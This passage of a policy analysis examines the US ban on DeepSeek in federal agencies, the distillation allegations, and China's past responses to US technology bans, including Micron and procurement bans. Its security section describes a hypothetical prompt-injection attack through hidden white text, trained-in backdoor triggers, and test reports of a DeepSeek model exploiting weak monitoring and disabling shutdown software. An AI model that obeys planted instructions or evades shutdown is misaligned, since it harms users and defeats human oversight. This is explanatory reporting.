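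The cost argument is weak for federal agencies, since they had little DeepSeek software to replace. It is stronger for contractors, who may have built products around a free model. Zhang cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Chinese models had accounted for more than 30% of American companies' use there every week since early February 2026, and as much as 46% in one week. Developers who use OpenRouter are probably more willing than most businesses to switch models for a lower price, so the share across the economy could be much smaller.

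CAISI's tests support part of the argument about price. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By spring 2026 that advantage had mostly reversed. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found close enough in ability and price for a comparison. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, costing from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI used the developers' listed prices, but a contractor that runs V4 Pro itself pays for processors and electricity instead.

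CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated that it trailed the best American models by about eight months. In an unpublished software engineering test, for example, V4 Pro solved 44% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 78%. CAISI also put all the models on one scale, on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times the odds. But many office tasks, such as sorting letters or summarising a file, don't need the best model, and a contractor could sensibly choose V4 Pro for those because it is cheaper. DeepSeek has released newer models since this test.

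### Which risks remain on American servers

Much of the dispute is about what changes when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it in the United States. CAISI did this with V4 Pro on rented cloud processors. An agency that did the same today might need an exception from the order.

| Risk | DeepSeek's own app or service | Downloaded model on an American server |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities obtain prompts from DeepSeek's servers | Present | Absent, unless other software sends data out |
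| DeepSeek collects account details or tracks devices | Present | Absent |
| Attackers exploit flaws in the phone app | Present | Absent |
| DeepSeek changes the model without telling the user | Possible | Absent, because the copy stays as it was |
| Attackers hijack an agent through hidden instructions | Present | Present, but the operator can limit what the agent may do |
| The model gives slanted answers | Present | Present, though further training may reduce it |
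| The developer has trained in a hidden behaviour | Possible | Possible |

Even two House committees that want less use of Chinese AI concluded in November 2026, after investigating Chinese models, that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when a company hosts the models on American soil, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

Washington replies that the model itself may be flawed, and the 2025 hijacking results give this some support. In the earlier example, the Department of Agriculture's search software uses R1 running in Virginia. An attacker could submit a loan application containing, in tiny white type, an instruction to send every other applicant's bank details to an outside address. R1 would read the file while answering an official's question and might treat the hidden sentence as a command. No data would leave if the software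 could only display text to the official, but if the company had also let the model send email, the bank details could go anywhere, even though the server is in Virginia.

But the attacker in this example could be a criminal gang in any country. A model that can be hijacked this easily is a poor product, and an agency could reject it for that reason without considering where its developer is based. A rule aimed at this danger would set a minimum standard of resistance to hijacking for every model, including American ones. CAISI's figures are also old, as they cover models from 2025. The published 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro covers ability and cost but reports no hijacking or jailbreaking tests.

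More recently, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Chinese AI-safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had better safeguards than its predecessors. On long tasks, however, the model could still obey deceptive instructions, take advantage of weak monitoring and disable software designed to switch it off. The group had no obvious interest in helping Washington justify a ban, which makes its criticisms more persuasive. DeepSeek has also paid for an outside assessment of a version of V4 Pro. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that DeepSeek did not review, change or veto the findings, and that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the findings.

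Hidden behaviour would be the most serious flaw and the hardest to rule out. A developer could train a model to work normally until a certain phrase appears and then, for example, write insecure code. Nobody can find this by reading the weights, which are a long list of numbers, and testers would have to try the right phrase. Neither of CAISI's published summaries reports such behaviour in a DeepSeek model, but the House committees made the possibility one of their five findings. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

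If tests can't settle the matter, officials have to decide by whether they trust the developer. Governments legitimately choose suppliers of locks, aircraft parts and much else this way. But the same reasoning applies to every Chinese developer, and no test result could clear any of them. The order doesn't apply this reasoning consistently. It is too narrow if the concern is all models trained under Chinese law, because it leaves out Qwen and Kimi, and too broad if the concern is mainly data reaching China, because it removes copies that send no data there.

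### The distillation allegations

American officials also object to DeepSeek's alleged distillation of American models. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but American companies forbid competitors to do it with theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic both said in early 2026 that DeepSeek and other Chinese firms had distilled American models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

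The US government took up the complaint in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate campaigns to distil American models. He argued that distillation let them release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and could also strip out safeguards. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the State Department then sent a cable telling its diplomats to raise the matter abroad, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the White House's claim as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*.

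Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek and five other firms of extracting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies said the firms got around bans on Chinese users by going through grey-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the value of the data the company had taken.

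Some of the dates in this account are hard to reconcile. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had announced R1 in January 2025. Its later updates to R1 and V3 could explain some of the entries, but it could not have used GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. The error may be only in the dates and does not rule out distillation, but the details are hard to rely on without the underlying evidence.

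News reports have connected distillation with the ban. *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026), for example, describes the two together. Mullin's order does not cite the September advisory, but it was issued more than six weeks earlier, so the missing citation tells us little. By July he could have cited the April memo or the companies' complaints, but his published reasons concern data and software flaws. The ban also would not protect American models from copying, because removing DeepSeek from the Department of Agriculture does not stop the company from querying them. If distillation influenced the decision, the ban works as a punishment or as a warning to other customers.

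### The Entity List entry that Washington held back

If the US government wanted to contain DeepSeek, it had a much stronger measure ready in the Entity List. In June 2026 Reuters reported that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the list the previous year, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but that the US Commerce Department had still not listed them. Miami Herald's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, which carries the Reuters story in full, attributes the delay to the administration's wish to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Its sources are unnamed, but it is publicly known that Washington had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest pause in more than a decade.

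The allegations behind the entry were more serious than any of the order's published reasons. A senior State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to get restricted American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. If officials believed this, the decision to wait is hard to defend on security grounds. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, complained that trade policy was "overshadowing" a critical national security tool. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, likewise treats the delay as a political decision to set aside the committee's conclusion.

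The episode counts against Beijing's account, since Washington passed up a chance to cut DeepSeek off from American technology and five weeks later issued a ban that did the company very little harm. But it also weakens the American claim that security alone decides these matters. Officials adjusted the timing of a security measure to suit relations with China, and they could have done the same with the DeepSeek order, which stayed out of public view from July to October. The order may even have been a milder substitute for the listing, though no public document shows this and different departments made the two decisions.

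### The House chairmen's report

Security and competition concerns mix most clearly in Congress. On 20 November 2026 two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published "Beijing's AI Playbook", a report of about 50 pages. They had spent seven months examining how American companies use Chinese open-weight models, with Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as case studies.

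Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One helps answer about 80,000 messages a day from guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor had broken the law.

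The chairmen compare this spread to that of the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment American carriers installed widely before Washington paid to remove it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing Chinese models later could also take years and cost taxpayers billions. The comparison fits the risk of dependence better than the risk of spying. DoorDash would need time to replace a model its systems rely on, just as a carrier needs time to replace equipment. But a telecoms supplier can keep sending updates to equipment it has sold, while DeepSeek cannot access or update a copy of R1 that someone has already downloaded.

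Much of the report concerns competition. The chairmen find that the United States has no open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on price and performance, and their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". They describe Beijing's support for open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. The subtitle of the press release, House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), refers to China trying to get American companies "addicted". Moolenaar and Garbarino had already acknowledged in a July letter to DoorDash, quoted in House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), that companies choose the models partly for their lower costs and greater customisation.

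Chinese commentators had called the DoorDash inquiry political from the start. Experts in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) saw it as an attempt by a country afraid of losing its technological dominance to slow the adoption of Chinese models. The November report partly supports this view, though the chairmen would answer that dependence on a rival state's technology is itself a security problem. The chairmen also do not speak for DHS. They are legislators writing mostly about private companies, and they published their report four months after Mullin issued his order.

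### How far the accusation holds

The evidence does not support the claim that security is only a pretext for banning the app and online service. Both would send federal data to China, whose intelligence agencies can demand it, and South Korea and several American states had acted on that risk long before Washington did. The ministry's charge that Washington has stretched the concept of national security is more convincing for American products that run DeepSeek models in isolation. The order's only security argument that applies to these products is its warning about malware and other flaws in the models, and DHS's published summary offers little evidence for it. CAISI's tests offer limited support because they concern older models and make a better case for a general standard than for a ban on one developer.

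There is evidence of containment as a motive, but it mostly comes from outside DHS. When CAISI published its 2025 results, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, celebrated American dominance and said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", a warning that would apply to French models as well as Chinese ones. In November two senior House Republicans urged Trump to support low-cost American models for the sake of economic security, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. These politicians plainly want American AI to win, but that does not show that Mullin acted for the same reason. The order is also poorly suited to that goal, because it leaves every private company free to use DeepSeek. The limits on chips slow Chinese developers far more and are a stronger example of containment for Beijing to cite.

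CISA's decisions on requests for exceptions could reveal more about motive than any official's statement. Letting agencies keep DeepSeek models that ran on isolated American servers, with tight limits on what the models could do, would suggest that CISA was weighing actual risks. The ministry's accusation would look considerably stronger if CISA refused such requests without examining the safeguards. CISA has published no decisions of either kind.

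## Huawei, ZTE and TikTok: China's answers to earlier US government bans

Before the DeepSeek order, the United States had several times barred its agencies from buying or using Chinese technology. These bans are the closest precedents because they removed the government as a customer but did not themselves stop the companies from selling to other Americans or buying American parts. Beijing protested each time. In December 2019 it also promised "every necessary measure", nearly the same words it later used about DeepSeek, but there is no sign that it acted.

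### Section 889 and Huawei's lawsuit

The House intelligence committee investigated the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE for a year and concluded in October 2012 that they "cannot be trusted to be free of foreign state influence", although it made no explicit finding of wrongdoing. Congress acted on that suspicion in August 2018 with Section 889 of the annual defence act. A federal judge, Mazzant, upheld the section in *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. et al v. United States of America* (2020), a ruling that includes the section's history and text.

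Section 889 bars agencies from buying any system or service in which Huawei or ZTE equipment is a substantial or essential component. It also bars them from contracting with companies that use such systems and from spending federal grants or loans on such systems. The ban on purchases began in August 2019 and the ban on contractors' own use a year later, according to Inside Government Contracts (2020). The bans also cover equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, which make radios and surveillance cameras, when it is used for security purposes. Equipment that cannot redirect or read users' data is exempt.

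Section 889's ban on contractors' own use is broader than anything in the DeepSeek order. If a company that trains Agriculture Department staff runs its office network on a Huawei router, the department cannot sign or renew a contract with it, even if the router never carries government work. The contract clause behind the DeepSeek order covers only what a contractor supplies to the government or uses in performing the contract. However, Section 889 did not order agencies to remove equipment they already had, and it gave everyone at least a year's notice.

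In its first response, Beijing said little about the purchasing ban. On 14 August 2018, the day after the act became law, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lu Kang urged Washington to abandon "Cold War thinking", as Zhou and Yu (2018) reported in *China strongly opposes NDAA signing in US*. The Commerce Ministry promised a "comprehensive assessment" of the law, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing ‘Strongly Dissatisfied’ With U.S. Defense Bill Targeting China* (2018). But the ministry focused on another part of the act, which tightened security reviews of foreign investment.

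China's tone sharpened a year later, when the US government published the rule that put the purchasing ban into effect. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying called the ban an "abuse of state power" and said China firmly supported the companies in going to court, according to VOA's *China Decries US Ban on Chinese Firms As 'Abuse of State Power'*. Huawei had already sued in a federal court in Texas on 6 March 2019.

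Huawei mainly argued that Section 889 was a bill of attainder, a law in which the legislature punishes a named party without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. It also argued that Congress had deprived it of property and liberty without due process, and had taken over the work of the courts and the executive by judging the facts about one company. Judge Amos Mazzant rejected all three claims on 18 February 2020. He agreed that the law singled out Huawei by name but found that it did not punish the company. He followed an appeals court that had described a similar ban on the antivirus company Kaspersky as no more than "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere" and upheld it.

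Some of Judge Mazzant's reasoning bears on the argument over DeepSeek. Huawei had said that Congress could have required security tests instead of banning a brand. Mazzant accepted the House committee's answer that the testing programmes of the time might create "a false sense of security". That is also the best defence of a ban on AI models in which testers cannot rule out hidden behaviour. Huawei had also quoted senators who wanted to put it out of business in the United States, one of whom proposed the "death penalty" for the company. Beijing could cite these remarks as strong evidence that the senators wanted to do more than protect federal networks. The judge held that a few senators did not speak for Congress, and that the law did not ban Huawei nationwide.

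Huawei's main argument was that the ban on it was a bill of attainder. DeepSeek could not simply reuse that argument, because the rule against such bills restrains the legislature, and a cabinet secretary issued the DeepSeek order.

There is no sign that Beijing tied any countermeasure to Section 889. Nine months later, in May 2019, Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, which hurt the company far more than losing federal customers. The two countries were also fighting a tariff war, so any Chinese retaliation on Huawei's behalf after that could have been a response to several American measures at once.

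### Drones, buses and railcars in the 2019 defence act

Trump signed the next defence act on 20 December 2019. It all but barred the Pentagon from buying drones from the Shenzhen company DJI, though the National Guard and other agencies could ask for exemptions, according to Wang and Tang's *China says it will monitor impact of US defence act*. The act also banned using federal funds to buy Chinese railcars and buses. Naharnet's *China Slams U.S. Defense Act over Trade Restrictions* predicted that this would reduce the profits of CRRC, a state-owned railcar maker, and BYD, which makes buses.

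This time the Commerce Ministry did object to the purchasing limits. At a briefing on 26 December, its spokesman Gao Feng said that they interfered with normal business and endangered global supply chains. He said China would watch how the act affected its companies and take "every necessary measure" to protect them. The ministry's transcript is titled *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of Commerce (December 26, 2019)*.

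Of the earlier statements about US government purchasing, this one is closest to the DeepSeek threat. The same ministry used almost the same phrase and made the same promise to keep watching. No countermeasure appears to have followed, perhaps because of the timing. Gao said at the same briefing that the two governments were checking the text of a first-stage trade deal. Retaliating over buses and drones could have endangered that deal, just as retaliating over DeepSeek in October 2026 could have spoiled the November summit in Shenzhen.

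### TikTok on government devices

In December 2022, Congress banned TikTok, a short-video app then owned by the Beijing company ByteDance, from federal devices as part of a large government funding package. On 27 February 2023, the White House budget office issued Young's *“No TikTok on Government Devices” Implementation Guidance* (2023), instructing agencies to carry out the ban. Agencies had 30 days to remove the app and 90 days to write the ban into their contracts and cancel any contract that required using it, according to CNN. The ban also covered contractors' equipment if a federal contract required its use, either expressly or to a significant extent, according to Professional Services Council's *“No TikTok on Government Devices” OMB Implementation Guidance* (2023).

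The TikTok ban is the closest match in form to the DeepSeek order, because it required removing the app as well as stopping future use. It also came after the White House and several departments, including Homeland Security and State, had restricted TikTok (Fortune, 2023), much as many agencies had blocked DeepSeek long before Mullin's order.

China's Foreign Ministry responded on 28 February 2023. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, asked how unsure of itself a superpower must be to fear a young people's favourite app. She accused Washington of "over-stretching the concept of national security", a charge she repeated almost word for word when asked about DeepSeek in 2026. She called for fair treatment of foreign companies but threatened nothing, although when asked about Taiwan that day, she warned Washington of "real consequences" if it did not change course. Both answers are in the ministry's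 *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 28, 2023*.

None of Beijing's later actions appears to have been a response to the device ban. It did use its export rules to keep some control over TikTok's algorithm, but that was part of the much larger dispute over whether ByteDance had to sell the app. The device ban had little effect on ByteDance because officials' work phones accounted for a tiny share of TikTok's American use.

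### When Washington closed the market to drones

DJI's later troubles show how Beijing behaves when an American ban also reaches private buyers. The Pentagon put DJI on its list of Chinese military companies in 2022, and DJI lost a court challenge to that label in September 2025, according to Caixin Global (2025). On 22 December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment for sale, added all foreign-made drones and their key components to its Covered List. New models on that list cannot get the approval they need to enter the American market.

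In *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Decision to Add Foreign-Made Drones*, the Commerce Ministry called the decision "unilateral bullying" and said China would take "all necessary measures" if the United States persisted. For months this looked like another routine threat. On 30 July 2026, just after the FCC banned new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots, the ministry again protested and demanded that Washington revoke the bans (Zhang, 2026, *China opposes US over import ban*).

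Six days later, Beijing announced countermeasures, which Wu and Leung (2026) describe in *China announces countermeasures against Washington, including controls on drone exports*. China introduced case-by-case reviews of exports to the United States of drones, their key parts and related technology. It banned dealings with six American entities, including the company Applied DNA Sciences and the campaign group Human Rights in China, and barred Compliance Testing LLC from doing business in China because it had worked with the FCC. It also opened a security investigation into imported printing software and office equipment. A separate agency stopped American firms from carrying out factory inspections for China's product-safety certificates.

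The ministry publicly cited an FCC ban on importing Chinese drones and DHS's decision to add 43 Chinese companies to a list that blocks goods made with forced labour. Wu and Leung describe these as recent moves, so the ministry may have meant an FCC step later than the December listing. Either way, Beijing was responding to restrictions on the whole American market, a much greater loss to Chinese exporters than the Pentagon's purchases.

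The controls on drone exports came more than seven months after the ministry promised "all necessary measures" over drones, and the US added further restrictions in between. By early December 2026, less than seven weeks had passed since the DeepSeek statement, so the lack of an announced response is weak evidence that none will come.

The ministry also attached a warning to the August package, calling its measures "generally restrained" but saying that China would take "further countermeasures" if Washington insisted on new restrictions, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). It is hard to say whether the DeepSeek order counts as a new restriction, because Mullin's department issued it on 24 July, before the warning, but did not publish it until October.

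### Why trade law gives Beijing little help

The general rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) forbid members to discriminate against imported goods, but they make an exception for goods that governments buy for their own use. Parties to a separate treaty, the Agreement on Government Procurement, promise not to discriminate against one another's products and suppliers in the government purchases they have agreed to open, which Baker McKenzie (2019) put at about $1.7 trillion a year. The United States is a party and China is not, so the treaty does not require Washington to give Chinese suppliers access.

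China applied to join the WTO's Government Procurement Agreement in December 2007, having committed to start talks when it entered the WTO, according to the trade site Djaghe. It last made a new offer in 2019. One obstacle was its demand for transitional terms that the agreement reserves for developing countries. But in September 2025 China said it would seek no new special treatment in WTO talks and indicated that its next offer would reflect this, Jean Heilman Grier (2025) wrote on Djaghe. In September 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative still listed China among the countries negotiating to join.

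Membership in the treaty would probably not have protected DeepSeek's federal business. Each party lists the agencies and products it opens to foreign suppliers, and governments can make exceptions for purchases they consider indispensable to national security, as the US surely would have done.

Staying outside the treaty also lets China shut foreign suppliers out of its government purchasing, as it has done to the European Union. On 20 June 2025 the European Commission excluded Chinese companies from public contracts for medical devices worth more than €5 million. On 6 July China's Finance Ministry published its own limits on European devices, effective the same day, according to CMS's *China retaliates against EU by limiting procurement of EU medical devices*. Companies from outside the EU could still bid, but European devices could make up no more than half the value of their contracts,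 China Daily reported. China's Commerce Ministry said the EU had left China no choice.

China's response was milder when Brussels proposed broader limits on foreign bidders in September 2026. China Daily's *China urges EU to revise rules of procurement* (2026) reports that the ministry expressed "grave concern" and promised to follow the legislation's progress. The proposal was not yet law, so this may be only an early response.

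Beijing did retaliate over government purchasing in the medical-device case. However, Brussels had shut all Chinese suppliers out of large contracts across a whole industry, and China could respond with a nearly identical limit. Copying the DeepSeek order would achieve little, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China, so Beijing would have to restrict some other American product.

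### How far the precedents go

China seems to have done no more than protest or make unfulfilled threats over Section 889, the purchasing limits of December 2019 and the TikTok device ban. This record is consistent, but three cases are very few. If China had a one-in-three chance of retaliating against each ban, and decided each case separately, it would still not retaliate against any of the three about 30% of the time.

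The cases also cannot be treated as independent tests of one policy. A trade deal was close in December 2019, and the dispute over Huawei soon escalated to much harsher measures. China wrote most of its current retaliation laws after 2019, so only the TikTok ban shows how it responds with powers similar to those it has now. If officials answered any of the three bans quietly, for example by delaying an American company's licence, the public record would not show it.

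The precedents give some reason to expect China to show restraint over DeepSeek, because the order resembles the TikTok ban in form and in its small direct cost. There is much less reason to expect restraint if private companies start dropping DeepSeek because of the order, since the harm would then spread beyond federal purchasing to the wider American market. In that case, Beijing's retaliation over the drone ban is a better guide than its purely verbal protest over TikTok.

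## Micron and other orders to stop buying American technology

On 21 May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data security, announced that products from the American company Micron had failed a security review. It told operators of "critical information infrastructure", such as telephone networks and power grids, to stop buying them. Micron is the largest American maker of memory chips, which every server needs, including those that run AI models. In this case and the DeepSeek order, both governments cited security to keep a named foreign supplier away from important buyers, but the damage to Micron was much greater than the damage to DeepSeek.

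Beijing has since barred or discouraged purchases of other American products. It published some of these measures, but others became known only through leaked documents and unnamed sources, so their scope is much less certain.

### How a cybersecurity review works

China's National Security Law of 2015 and Cybersecurity Law of 2016 allow the state to review technology that might affect national security. The *Cybersecurity Review Measures* (2021) set out the steps. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued the measures jointly with 12 other bodies, including the Commerce Ministry, the Finance Ministry and the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency.

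The buyer normally starts a review. Suppose a power company in Sichuan wants American servers for its control centre. It must judge whether the servers could threaten national security once they are in use. If they could, it sends an analysis and the draft contract to the Cybersecurity Review Office, a unit of the CAC. It must also have the supplier promise not to take data illegally and not to cut off supplies or technical support without good reason. An American supplier might find the promise about supplies awkward, since the US government could order it to stop deliveries.

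The office has 10 working days to decide whether to hold a review. The preliminary review takes up to 30 working days, or 45 in a complicated case, and the other bodies then have 15 working days to comment. If they all agree, the office tells the power company the result. Otherwise, the case moves to a special procedure. This normally lasts up to 90 working days and needs approval from the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body above the CAC.

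Article 16 of the Measures also explicitly lets the state start a review itself. If any of the 13 bodies believes that a product may affect national security, the office can review it once the party commission approves. The Commerce Ministry could therefore trigger a review of an American supplier, although the CAC would run it. White & Case's *China Issued New Measures for Cybersecurity Review in 2022* reads the rules the same way, but DigiChina's *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China’s Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023), an analysis from a Stanford University project, found no explicit provision for the state to start a review.

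Reviewers look for risks such as sabotage and stolen data, but they also consider whether "political, diplomatic, trade or other factors" could interrupt supplies. An American product could fail on that ground even if it had no technical flaw.

Separate regulations, which DigiChina published in English as *Translation: Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations* (2021), define which operators a failed review affects. They cover operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning important networks and computer systems in fields such as telecoms, energy, transport, water, finance, public services and defence technology, where a failure or data leak could gravely harm the country. The department in charge of each industry writes its own criteria, identifies the systems that meet them and notifies their operators and the police ministry. The regulations do not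 require it to publish the operators' names, so a foreign supplier may not know which of its customers are covered. An operator that skips a required review faces a fine of one to ten times the purchase price, and the responsible managers face separate fines.

The CAC has sometimes opened a case before updating its rules to cover it. In July 2021 it opened a review of DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, two days after DiDi sold shares in New York. Days later it proposed adding foreign share listings to the grounds for review. The case ended in a fine of about $1.2 billion.

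### The case against Micron

The CAC opened its review of Micron on 31 March 2023 with a notice little more than one sentence long. The notice mentioned supply-chain security and hidden problems in products but described no incident. Micron was the first foreign chip company to face such a review, according to the South China Morning Post.

Washington had restricted sales of advanced semiconductors to China in October 2022. According to an analysis on Mondaq, it also put Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese competitor of Micron, on the Entity List that year. The analysis says the same of ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), but Washington had not listed that company as of June 2026. Chinese media accused Micron of lobbying for American restrictions and profiting from them. DigiChina did not check this accusation, but considered its popularity in China important for understanding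 the review.

Hong Yanqing, a Chinese law professor whose commentary DigiChina translated, pointed to the part of the rules about interrupted supplies. He wrote that anyone following the technology contest would have their own idea of why Micron was under review, and mentioned that Washington's frequent changes to its export rules had shocked the chip industry. On this view, American policy was part of the security case against Micron.

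Micron was also easy to replace, because Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea sell similar chips and Chinese companies make some too. According to the Mondaq analysis, Beijing was therefore less likely to retaliate against American chip makers whose products had fewer substitutes.

The review took just over seven weeks, which fits the ordinary timetable. The CAC announced that Micron's products had "serious network security risks", according to the translation in Reuters' *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases*. It never specified the risks or the products affected, as the South China Morning Post's *China fails Micron’s products in security review, bars some purchases* pointed out. DigiChina had asked in April whether the CAC would judge each use of a product separately or ban the whole supplier. The CAC chose something close to a ban on the supplier for operators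 of critical infrastructure.

The US Commerce Department replied that the CAC's claims had "no basis in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023). Outsiders could not test either government's position because the CAC had published no evidence for its claims. DHS was more open about its reasons for banning DeepSeek.

*Micron fails cybersecurity review in China, meaning its products could be banned* (2023), an article in the state-run Global Times, called the case "individual", or isolated, and said it would not affect China's policy of opening its markets. But Asia Times found commenters on Chinese news sites and social media who saw the ban as retaliation for American technology controls. One warned companies not to eat Chinese food while smashing the Chinese pot.

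The CAC called the review "a necessary measure to maintain national security" (quoted in The Aerospace Corporation, 2023). The Commerce Ministry uses similar wording in the DeepSeek dispute when it promises "necessary measures", which could include a security review that no official ever calls a countermeasure.

### Micron's retreat from Chinese servers

Micron earned more than 10% of its revenue in China when the review began, according to WilmerHale's *China Launches Cybersecurity Review Against Micron* (2023). Its shares fell as much as 5% on the first trading day after the decision, Bloomberg Law's *Micron Drops After China Claims Its Chips Pose Security Risk* (2023) reported. The longer-term loss was probably worse, because Chinese companies were about to build data centres rapidly. Investment in computing data centres in China rose ninefold in 2024 to 24.7 billion yuan (about $3.4 billion),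 according to Reuters' count from government purchasing documents.

Micron largely missed this boom. In October 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people briefed on the decision, that the company would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because the business had never recovered from the ban (*Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban, sources say*, Air Freight News). Samsung and SK Hynix had gained from Micron's absence, as had YMTC and CXMT, which were expanding with government support.

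Despite the retreat, Micron planned to keep selling server chips to two Chinese customers with large data centres abroad, one of them the computer maker Lenovo. It would also keep supplying Chinese car and phone makers, and it was expanding a packaging plant in Xian. Packaging is the last stage of chip production, in which a factory encloses the chip and adds its connections.

Mainland China accounted for about 14% of Micron's revenue in 2023, 12% in 2024 and 7% in 2025, according to figures from the Chinese news site Guancha, translated by Chinascope. The falling share exaggerates the effect of the ban, because demand for AI data centres was pushing up Micron's sales elsewhere and China's share could have fallen even if Chinese sales had held steady. Micron reported record quarterly revenue around the time it gave up on China's server market, which suggests that the company lost good business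 because of the ban but was not endangered by it.

The ban on Micron did so much damage partly because it reached beyond the government to telecoms companies, banks and other operators that bought a great deal of memory. Mullin's order, by comparison, binds civilian agencies that barely used DeepSeek. The CAC's instruction may also have put off buyers it didn't cover. A private data centre hoping to win a state-owned bank as a customer, for example, would have had good reason to choose Samsung.

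### The government purchasing ban of June 2026

On 22 June 2026, China's Finance Ministry issued an order closer in form to an American purchasing ban. 扬子晚报's *财政部：在政府采购活动中对46家美国企业采取相关措施* (2026) contains the text, which has two articles. The first bars government purchasers from buying products made by 46 American companies, and the second puts the ban into effect immediately. The ministry sent the order to central government bodies and provincial finance departments. It cited "relevant laws and regulations" without naming any, and gave no reason.

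The list includes Lockheed Martin, Raytheon Missile Systems and Dedrone, a drone company, according to China Daily's *China bans government procurement from 46 US companies* (2026). Products that American-owned companies make in China are exempt. The exemption protects local factories and jobs and makes the ban milder than a rule that covers affiliated companies, such as Mullin's.

The trigger for the purchasing ban is fairly clear, unlike in the Micron case. On 8 June the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and others to its list of "Chinese military companies". The next day China's Foreign Ministry demanded that Washington correct its mistake and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organisation that tracks export controls. The purchasing ban followed 13 days later, and on the same day the Commerce Ministry barred exports of dual-use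 goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies.

Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) judged the two steps a likely response to the Pentagon's list. The Associated Press called the sanctions "tit-for-tat" in a story Fortune ran as *China sanctions 10 U.S. defense companies in tit-for-tat response* (2026). Asked about both steps at its press conference on 25 June, the Commerce Ministry largely confirmed this, saying it had acted to protect national security and "in response to" Washington's "egregious practice" of listing Chinese companies.

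This is a better precedent than Micron for a response to the DeepSeek order. An official promise of "necessary measures" led within two weeks to a published ban on named American companies. The November 2025 truce was in force at the time, so it did not rule out retaliation of this kind.

But the ban probably cost its targets little. The United States already has an arms embargo on China, so Lockheed Martin had few sales to Chinese agencies to lose. Beijing could copy this approach if it wanted to reply visibly to Mullin without upsetting trade. The provocation in June was also much bigger, since the Pentagon had labelled several of China's largest companies as military companies. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of trade restrictions, lists the purchasing ban as in force with no end date.

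### Security software and Palo Alto Networks

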